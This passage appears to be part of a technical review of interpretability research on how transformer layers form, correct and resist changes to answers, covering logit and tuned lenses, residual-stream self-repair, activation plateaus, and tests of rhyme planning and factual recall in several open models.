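*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) found that late layers improved answers instead. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts that differ only in a detail such as a negation, so that the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. Subtracting the margin between the two answer words in one context from the margin in the other cancels any general preference for one of the words. Across 17 models, middle layers favoured the wrong answer before later layers reversed the preference.

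To test whether the late layers did the correcting, Deng removed everything the last 15% of layers add. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B dropped only from 98% to 95%. But as the account predicts, 11% of answers flipped among the third of items that had leaned furthest towards the wrong answer, compared with none among the third that had leaned least. On a second task, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%.

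This is good evidence that late layers can correct an answer within one forward pass. The corrections were rare, though, and the questions were easy, with accuracy of at least 97% in every model. The experiment doesn't measure how often late layers fail to correct a mistake on harder questions.

Deng also showed that the detour through the wrong answer depends on training. Fine-tuning with a penalty on wrong preferences in the middle layers reduced it by 67 to 70%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the final answers made it up to 2.8 times as large. Both versions answered new questions perfectly, so models with the same architecture and accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on late correction.

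### What a lens can miss

The logit lens can make the answer seem to form at a later layer than it did. This happens when a layer represents the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet decode, so the lens shows nonsense or another word.

Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's error by comparing how often it predicts each token with how often the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

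The tuned lens makes two corrections before it applies the final step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the format of layer $\ell$ into that of the last layer. Training adjusts both and leaves the model unchanged. Belrose and colleagues then took the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output and erased them from the internal states of Pythia 410M. Directions with a large effect on the tuned lens generally also had a large effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

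The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about where answers settle. Belrose and colleagues tested whether questions that a model learns late in training also settle at deeper layers. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

The logit lens can show an answer later than the layer where the model settles on it, but the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, can show it too early. If the internal state represents Dallas, and "Austin" usually follows in such cases, the tuned lens can learn to translate Dallas into "Austin" before the model has done so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps this way, and cites evidence that it skips them even more than the logit lens does.

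Deng's experiment had both problems. In Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed a large lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer. When Deng copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from it, the lean was only 0.023. A tuned lens trained on sentences like those in the test reduced the lean, but the lean reappeared with a tuned lens trained on general text. The lens trained on test-like sentences had apparently learned to make the correction that the late layers normally make.

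The early guesses in Gupta's study also depend on the lens. With the logit lens, most top tokens in the early layers were rare words instead of frequent ones. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens defaults to frequent words when a state contains little information. They retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which makes that explanation less likely, at least for that word. The finding that later layers replace the first guess does not depend on whether the early guesses are frequent words, because arbitrary rare words would seldom be the final prediction either.

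The Jacobian lens replaces the trained translation with a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final-layer states at the same and later positions. The reading is $\text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\,W_U$. The lens isn't trained to imitate the output, so it avoids the main worry about the tuned lens. But it uses the same average for every input, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, calls the lens approximate.

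### Reading the state at the wrong token

Even a perfect lens misleads when applied at the wrong position. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended either the right or a wrong one-word answer to 300 factual queries, then used the logit lens on the internal states at the appended word to compare the scores of the two answers. After a right answer, the right word had 72 to 93% of their combined probability at the output. After a wrong answer, its share fell as low as 8% in several models, making the wrong word about 11.5 times as likely as the right one. Marín says this pattern looks from outside like the model rejecting a wrong answer.

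At that position, however, the model is already predicting the next token. After "the capital of Texas is Houston", that is likely to be a comma or a full stop, not "Austin" or "Houston", so comparing the two cities' scores there doesn't show which one the model represents as correct. Lys and colleagues also found that in Gemma-2-2B, the state at a position decodes to the input token until around layer 17. That alone would favour whichever answer the text gave, right or wrong. Marín concedes that the model may simply be conforming to the word it was given, and proposes appending a random word as a control.

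Marín also patched states from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time, and found no range of layers that consistently restored the right word in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B. This result is hard to interpret because the two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing that token's whole state at any layer should reproduce the right-answer run from that layer on. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is an error in the patching.

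The linear probe results are more reliable. In the middle layers of the Llama models, the probes distinguished right-answer runs from wrong-answer runs with 74 to 85% accuracy. So once the wrong word is in the text, the activations contain some information about the error, which the model might use when processing later tokens. Finding out when the model settled on that word requires reading the activations at the token before it.

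## How later layers undo imposed changes

In active restoration, later layers push the stream back towards the values it would have had without the change. Suppose an experimenter adds 10 units along some direction to the stream after layer 12. If layer 13 would normally have added 1 unit along that direction but now subtracts 3, the gap between the two runs shrinks from 10 units to 6. A few more layers that respond this way would remove most of the change. This response can remove an error, but it can also weaken a repair.

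### Neighbouring layers oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues looked for this kind of opposition in ordinary runs by measuring the cosine similarity between the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the five model families that showed the opposition (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers' updates averaged about −0.2 and was in some cases as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed partly the same way.

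If two neighbouring updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Chance would almost never produce a cosine that far from zero. Random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, typically have cosines within about 0.016 of zero. Real updates vary along fewer directions than random vectors, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers' updates at different tokens. Those cosines averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

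The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the MLPs did most of the cancelling. It was more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. The number of cancelling pairs of layers per token also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context.

Like OLMo 7B, two OLMo 2 models lacked the pattern early in training and learned it gradually, before any fine-tuning. Pre-norm can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in Gemma 2, which normalises both the input and the output of each part of a layer, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only the output. Pre-norm may still encourage the pattern. It removes information about the stream's length from each layer's input, so a layer may write too much and the next layer may then remove the excess.

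To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the earlier layer's update the next layer received. When they doubled the update, the next layer's update pointed more strongly against it. When they removed it, the next layer's update often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, partly replacing it. Between these two settings, the cosine between the two layers' updates changed almost linearly with the amount received.

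The next layer pulls the amount of whatever the previous layer writes to the stream back towards its usual level. This can help when the previous layer has written too much of something wrong. But if an experimenter doubles a correct signal because it is too weak, the next layer counteracts that change too.

The opposition began to weaken once the researchers added more than about twice the layer's own output. Normalisation probably explains this. When the added vector already dominates the stream, making it longer hardly changes the rescaled copy that the next layer reads, so that layer's response stops growing, while the added vector can grow without limit. A strong enough change will therefore get through, though it may drown out much of what the stream held before.

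These findings suggest that an additive stream doesn't preserve every early mistake. But layers mostly oppose the update from the layer immediately before them. If a wrong signal remains after the next layer, the layers after that don't oppose it to a comparable degree, at least on average over whole updates.

### Which parts of an update the next layer cancels

If a layer's input changes by a small amount $\Delta$, its update changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian matrix. If $\Delta$ lies along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the update changes by about $\lambda\Delta$. The residual stream also carries $\Delta$ forward, so the total change after the layer is about $(1+\lambda)\Delta$.

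Suppose an experimenter adds 2 units along a direction. If the direction's eigenvalue is −1, the layer subtracts 2 units and none of the change is left. If the eigenvalue is 0, the layer doesn't respond and the 2 units remain. If it is +0.5, the layer adds 1 unit and passes on 3.

Patrawala and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a layer opposed the previous one. In each case, they took the 50 strongest directions in the earlier layer's update and found the later layer's eigenvalues for them. The eigenvalues clustered around two values, −1 and +0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0. So the opposing layer cancels some parts of the earlier update almost completely and amplifies others. An outside change could be cancelled or amplified, depending on its direction, but cancellation seems more common, since about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative.

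The fifty directions accounted for only a little more than 15% of the earlier update's variance. The researchers also used a symmetrised Jacobian, $\tfrac{1}{2}(J+J^\top)$, which measures how much a layer adds along the direction of the change but not what it adds at right angles to it. If a layer moved information from one direction to another, perhaps into a format that later layers can use, this would look like cancellation along the old direction even though the information survived.

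They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from attention, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand". They say they did not test this "propose-and-reject" hypothesis. Moving information between directions could produce some of the same results.

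### Activation plateaus and stable regions

If many layers in a row restore the residual stream, small changes to it should have little effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the states after the first layer at the last token of two prompts, and replaced the first state with a mixture of the two, gradually increasing the second state's share. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final state had moved.

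One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As the share of the second state grew, the output barely changed at first, then changed abruptly, then stayed nearly flat. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas that produce them stable regions. The curves were close to straight lines in models with random weights, and became sharper with more training and in larger models, so training produces the plateaus too. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

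Plateaus make it easy to misjudge whether a model resists correction. If the boundary lies halfway between two states, moving 30% of the way from one to the other may do almost nothing, while moving 60% of the way may have nearly the full effect. An experimenter who tried only one of these changes would reach a conclusion about resistance that depended on which one they tried. The size threshold that Jacopin found for disturbances in factual recall is consistent with this.

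In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined the states that lie between real activations. They rotated a state in a full circle without changing its length and measured where a block of layers squeezed neighbouring states together and where it spread them apart. The layers moved states near a real activation closer together, but usually pushed states apart in a zone between two real activations. They describe the result as a set of separate basins that each draw in nearby states.

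They also made artificial states with the same average and the same correlations between entries as real ones. Pairs of these usually shared a single basin. At many layers the artificial states also became shorter, while real ones generally grow. The layers' updates must have pointed against these states, which is unlikely to happen by chance. After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at a rate closer to that of real states. It looks as if the layers were restoring them towards the kinds of states that real text produces.

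But later layers do not always return a state to where it started. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the direction that separates refusing a request from complying with it. Moving the state into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request, and the later layers did not restore the original response.

### Whether meaningful changes survive better than noise

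Researchers commonly assume that models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions. If so, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature produces a little interference along many others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves. In theory, it should therefore respond more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to a blend of several.

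Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They made directions for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth and languages, by taking the difference between the model's average states on contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, they took the state at the last token after layer 2 and rotated it towards one of these directions, keeping its length fixed. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer had moved.

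The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves this later state by more than a set threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest movement the weaker direction could produce. Each movement was the median over 30 short texts.

Next they rotated the state towards mixtures of two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. They fitted an exponent $p$ so that

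$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

Suppose each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. If $p=2$, an even mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees, so the model is equally sensitive to the mixture and the pure directions. If $p$ is extremely large, the mixture has to reach 45 degrees, because the plateau breaks only when the mixture's component along one of the two directions is large enough to break it alone. An exponent above 2 therefore means the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

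| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse features from an autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models. When the researchers gradually turned these directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2.

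The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of $p=2.3$, the even mixture in the example breaks the plateau at 31.5 degrees instead of 30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their concept directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately inaccurate. Even an exponent of 3.4 would raise the angle only to about 35 degrees.

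They also discuss whether the plateaus might come from a general robustness unrelated to error correction. Or the layers might push unusual states back towards typical ones without treating individual feature directions specially, which would fit the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found. In either case, the experiment tested only whether a change was meaningful, not whether it supported or opposed the answer that was already leading.

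### Recovery after an injection or a displacement

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal" to Llama 3.1 8B at the tokens of a single sentence. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the residual streams with and without the added vector moved back towards 1, and the part of their difference along that vector shrank roughly exponentially.

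The cosine could rise simply because the stream grows. The shrinking difference along the injected vector is better evidence that later layers undo the change. That difference was not divided by the stream's length, so it could shrink only if later layers wrote against the injected vector. But it covers only one direction, and the injection may still have had effects along others.

The injection did have a lasting effect. The researchers told the model that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought and asked which one. After injections at layer 2, the model named the right sentence in up to 88% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Attention had evidently carried the information to other tokens while the original vector was fading. In a version with five sentences, attention from the last token increased most toward the right sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3. At the last token,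 the logit lens gave the right answer in 28% of cases at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20.

The residual stream can recover from an imposed change at one token while the answer at another token stays changed. This recovery happens inside the forward pass, unlike the restarts in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which happen in the generated text.

When Hahami and colleagues injected the vector at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance. They attribute this partly to recovery, which is doubtful because a late injection passes through fewer layers that could shrink it. They also suggest that too few layers remain to move the information to the last token and turn it into an answer, which is more convincing. In addition, they used the same range of injection strengths at every depth. Because the residual stream vector is longer in later layers, late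 injections changed its direction less.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to plot the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B on a plane. They then replaced the entire state at the last token of a prompt with states from a grid of points on that plane. States replaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return to the path the original state would have followed, while those replaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it.

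The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence against restoration, because that is the model's last layer and leaves almost no room to recover. The successes in the middle layers are also weak evidence, because they come from a single prompt and concern two dimensions out of 4,096. The plane was based on states from all layers together, so a position on it may mostly reflect depth. A displaced state could also rejoin the usual path and still lead to a different answer. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

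### Self-repair after a component is removed

An older way to disturb a model is to remove one of its components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers, one at a time, from a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They tested the model on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed a layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of what that layer normally contributes to the score of the model's top token.

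The repair had two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. On one prompt, for example, when the researchers removed attention layer 18, layer 20 made up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* is named for this behavior, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The other source was late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score but lowered it less when the removal had already weakened that token. Near layer 23 of 32, this smaller reduction accounted for almost all of the repair.

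In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later components might make up for little of the lost effect at one token and overcompensate at another.

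Much of this repair may happen without any component detecting damage. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a token's score and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net gain of $0.3x$. If an experimenter removes the head, the neuron also stops subtracting, so the score drops by only $0.3x$, as if the model had repaired 70% of the damage. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of it.

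The final normalisation also partly offsets the removal of a head. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5. If removing the head also shortens the final vector by 2%, normalisation scales up what remains by about 2%. The score is then about 14.8 instead of 14.5, so more than half of the loss is recovered. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

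Neither anti-erasure nor the final normalisation's rescaling is good evidence that later layers protect the leading answer. In anti-erasure, the late neurons were already lowering the top token's score in the undisturbed model. The rescaling can restore that score, but it never changes which token leads. Rushing and Nanda also warn that removing a component can put the model in a state that no input would produce, and that this may cause some of the self-repair.

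Rushing and Nanda also propose a more general hypothesis, which they call iterative inference. On this account, many components can do similar jobs, and each reduces the error that remains in the model's current guess. If one component fails, a later one can do its job. The answer would return because later layers still have access to the information that supports it, and different information should lead to a different answer. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, and Rushing and Nanda note that some basic attention heads don't seem to have substitutes.

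### Protecting an answer or removing noise

In many of these experiments, protecting the answer and removing noise would both return the model to its original state, because the undisturbed run already gave a reasonable answer and the imposed change was irrelevant to the question.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied damage to the input itself, which leaves no correct state from an earlier layer to return to. They trained small transformers without MLPs on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers wrong or missing. The models often predicted the right next number, although they had never seen damaged sequences in training.

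To see how the models did this, Garg and Beck replaced states from the damaged run with states from a clean one. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, replacing the state at a damaged position affected the output about 20 times as much as replacing one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing states at intact positions had the larger effect. The same reversal occurred in pretrained language models, at depths that varied with the task. The models seem to have removed the noise by recovering the answer from the remaining evidence. Further training on damaged sequences strengthened this ability considerably. Before it, the ten-layer model still got half the answers right with 40% of the numbers damaged, and afterwards it did so with 90% damaged.

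A direct test would start with a run in which a wrong answer leads even though the text contains good evidence for the right one. The experimenter would add changes of equal length at the same layer and token. Some would point in random directions, some in a meaningful direction that favours the leading answer, and some in an equally meaningful direction that opposes it. If later layers only remove noise, the random changes should shrink most and the other two kinds should shrink by similar amounts. If later layers preserve the leading answer, changes that oppose it should shrink more than changes that favour it. The experimenter would also measure the effect along the direction between the two answers' tokens, because the residual stream as a whole can recover while the lead changes.

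None of the experiments above sorted changes in this way, but several results favour noise removal. Concept directions broke plateaus somewhat more easily than mixtures did. A move into the refusal basin lasted. In Rana's experiment, late moves towards the right answer usually worked, while random ones almost never did. But the changes in the last two results may have been large enough to cross a boundary, and smaller ones might still have disappeared.

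Noise removal can also keep a wrong answer in place without favouring it. If an early layer has moved the state well inside the region for "Florida", a small push towards "Tallahassee" may shrink just as a random push would, whether it comes from an experimenter or from a later layer responding to weak evidence for the right city.

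## Testing whether an early decision can be reversed: rhyme and factual recall

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for early decisions, because a model can choose the last word of the second line before it writes the rest of that line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found such a choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku (described in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026). They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Sparse features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

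The researchers could also inject a feature for a word that didn't fit the poem, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the new line contained the injected word in 70% of cases, according to Jacopin, and the injection worked only at the line break. An experimenter can therefore usually change this early decision at the point where the model makes it. The experiment could not show whether Haiku would reverse the decision without intervention, because nothing in the poems favored dropping "rabbit".

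### The claim that no layer corrects an early commitment

Jacopin tried to replicate the finding in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), and drew a much stronger conclusion. In Jacopin's account, a transformer commits to an answer in its early layers, certain attention heads carry that commitment to the output, and no layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong. Jacopin calls this pattern prolepsis, from the Greek for taking something beforehand.

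The experiments used features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is a separately trained model that approximates the MLPs with sparse features. Each feature can write to several later layers. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at one token of the prompt at a time. The probability that the model would write "around" next was about 0.00000005 for every token except the last, where it was 0.457.

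The first version of the paper called this last token the planning site and treated it as the counterpart of Haiku's line break. A note added to the second version, in July 2026, corrects this. In these small models, the same intervention at the line break has no effect. The correction matters because injecting "around" at the last token of the prompt raises the score of the very next word, so no text lies between the supposed decision and its result. The supposed decision also comes late in the network, since the "around" feature writes to layers 22 to 25, the last four in Gemma.

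Strong effects were also rare. Jacopin tested 136 combinations of a prompt and an injected word. In 95 of them (70%), the injected word's probability was highest when the injection was at the last token. But that probability reached 0.1 in only 9 combinations and stayed below one in a million in 98. The main text gives 0.483 as the highest probability, although an appendix lists 0.986 for the word "at". A transcoder with more features did no better overall. Its highest probability was 0.522, and 16 of 264 combinations reached at least 0.1. Anthropic's 70% is a different measure, the share of poems in which Haiku wrote the injected word.

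Gemma 2 2B may not have decided on the rhyme early. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of the model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that represented a later word and, when suppressed, changed both that word and the words leading up to it. They found none. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it.

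That result comes from a single couplet, and Jacopin used the base version of the model. Gemma 2 2B can plan ahead in other tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, Nainani and colleagues found that a feature for the "1" that selects this element was active several tokens before the "1" appeared. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early, and the code failed. So the model's size doesn't rule out planning, but there is little evidence that the model planned its rhymes.

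Two of Jacopin's own results suggest that late layers do overturn rhymes. Gemma normally rhymed in 2 of 10 couplets, but in 8 of 10 when Jacopin skipped its last two layers. Ten couplets is a small sample, but if the result holds, those layers were replacing rhyming words with words that didn't rhyme. In Llama, the logit lens showed rhyming words in layers 11 to 14 that had disappeared by layer 15, the last layer.

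Jacopin interprets the Llama result as a search that never led to a commitment, and suggests that commitment needs more than 16 layers. This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute. If a word counts as a commitment when it lasts until the output and as a search when it disappears, no reversal can be evidence against the claim that commitments are irrevocable.

The evidence about attention heads is also indirect. Jacopin measured how strongly each head attended to the injection site before and after the intervention. In Gemma, head 5 in layer 21 changed most, with its attention weight falling from 0.316 to 0.270. In Llama, a different head changed most for each rhyme group. A change in attention doesn't show that a head carries the decision. Showing that would require changing the head's output and checking whether the answer changes.

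### Adding a contrary feature in the last three layers

Jacopin tested directly whether an early decision could be reversed, using one prompt in Gemma. Jacopin repeated the earlier suppression and injection of "around", which again gave a probability of 0.457. While keeping these interventions in place, Jacopin then injected a feature for "back" at the same token, but only in layers 23 to 25, and gradually increased its strength to twice that of the "around" injection.

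| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Lead of "around" in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.0000000008 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.00000001 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.00000012 | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | 0.0000013 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.000014 | 10.5 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals the difference between the two words' scores. By this measure, the contrary feature cut the lead of "around" over "back" almost in half. Each increase of 5 in strength removed about 2.4 points, with hardly any levelling off. If that continued, "back" would overtake "around" at a strength of about 42, although an injection that strong might disrupt the model in other ways. Jacopin concludes from the probabilities that the commitment is irrevocable, because "around" became slightly more likely and "back" stayed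 near zero, but the shrinking difference in scores suggests otherwise.

This looks like plain inertia, because "back" started 20 points behind and the correction was too small to close the gap. The steady probability of "around" adds little evidence, because a word with a probability of 0.000014 can't noticeably lower another word's probability.

Jacopin also imposed the commitment in this test on the model. He kept injecting "around" in layers 22 to 25, which include all three layers where "back" was added, and kept suppressing the original rhyme. A late layer that removed "around" would have had to counteract the ongoing injection.

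The test also didn't include a run with "back" alone, so we can't tell whether the "around" injection blocked the correction or the correction was simply too weak to work at those layers. The second explanation is plausible because the "back" feature belongs to layer 20, and the test left out whatever it would have written before layer 23. Elsewhere in the paper, injections that started later had smaller effects. Those starting at layer 16 multiplied the probability of the injected word by 160,000, while those starting at layer 25 multiplied it by only 610.

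As further evidence, Jacopin cites head 5 in layer 21, describing it as locked because its attention to the injection site shifted by 0.023 from the undisturbed run at every strength of "back". But "back" couldn't have affected this head, because it enters at layer 23, after layer 21 has finished its work. Even "around" enters one layer too late to affect it. The shift probably came from suppressing the original rhyme, since that suppression began at layer 16. The head therefore can't have been sustaining the commitment to "around" in this test.

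Jacopin acknowledges that the experiments can't rule out the possibility that irrevocability is a general property of residual streams, in which dominant directions tend to persist. That would explain irrevocability without a special commitment mechanism, and would also predict the steady, proportional decline in the table.

### Why late changes to a fact can fail

Jacopin tested factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B with 89 pairs of prompts about different subjects, all of which the model completed correctly. The test replaced the states at the subject's tokens in one prompt with those from the other, four layers at a time. Replacing them in layers 0 to 3 changed 22.5% of predictions, and in layers 8 to 11 it changed 17.6%, but in layers 12 to 15 it changed none of 596. Jacopin concludes that the model's factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

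The replacements still worked nearly as well in the third quarter of the model as in the first, so even taken at face value, this isn't an early commitment. The way information moves between tokens also provides a simpler explanation for the drop to zero.

In the Dallas sentence, changing the city token stopped affecting the answer once attention had copied the information to the last token, where the answer was still easy to change. Late replacements at the subject's tokens in Llama may have failed for the same reason. The final layer's output at those tokens can't affect the answer, because there is no later layer to use it.

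Rhymes show the same movement of information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from a matching line, then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, this worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth. At layer 33, the line-break replacement produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions, averaged over five pairs of lines.

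Attention copied the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break, where it could still be changed. Testing only the rhyme word would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model fixed its rhyme at layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads copied from the rhyme word, the model switched to the new rhyme 57% of the time.

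Another of Jacopin's experiments also suggests that facts can still be changed in late layers. To check that ordinary steering worked, Jacopin added a vector for the difference between France and Germany. The model's answer changed from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, whichever layer Jacopin added the vector to.

Jacopin found that factual recall absorbed changes smaller than about 1.2 times the distance between the two prompts' states, which is a fairly high threshold. Changes to rhymes showed no such threshold, and their effect grew roughly in proportion to their strength. So even if absorption protects facts, it can't explain why rhymes can't be reversed.

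Absorption can occur even if the model isn't preserving its earlier answer. If the prompt contains "France", later layers can attend to that word again and restore "Paris" because the prompt supports it.

### Rhyme plans in other models

Jacopin also tried to change Gemma's rhymes with six methods that don't replace suppressed transcoder features with a rhyme's own. None made the target word the model's top prediction. The first version of the paper concluded that transcoders were necessary to observe planning. The second version limits this conclusion to the methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues, who had already changed rhymes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with ordinary steering vectors. Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

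For each pair of rhymes, they took the average state at one token in lines with the first rhyme, $\bar{x}_1$, and in lines with the second, $\bar{x}_2$. They then added

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

to the residual stream at that token. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with a vector for the rhyme "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

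Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. At the line break, it had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Jacopin's vectors may have failed because they were applied at the final token of the prompt. Jacopin's test was also stricter, since it required a specific word to become the top prediction, while Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the right rhyme. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the choice between "night" and "light", the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word.

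Maar and colleagues also blocked later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to parts of the first line. The model still rhymed well when either the line break or the last word was blocked, but not when both were. An edit at the line break therefore competes with the original rhyme, which is still available to later tokens from the last word. The researchers suggest this is why steering at the line break was somewhat less effective. A second copy of the information is enough to produce this effect, which could easily be mistaken for resistance to correction.

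Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a stricter standard for planning, which requires a model to represent a later word in a way that both leads it to write that word and shapes the words before it. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the next word should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an". Suppressing that model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

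These models planned less when writing couplets. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the larger models write most of the second line with little influence from the rhyme, then attend back to the first line near the end to retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets.

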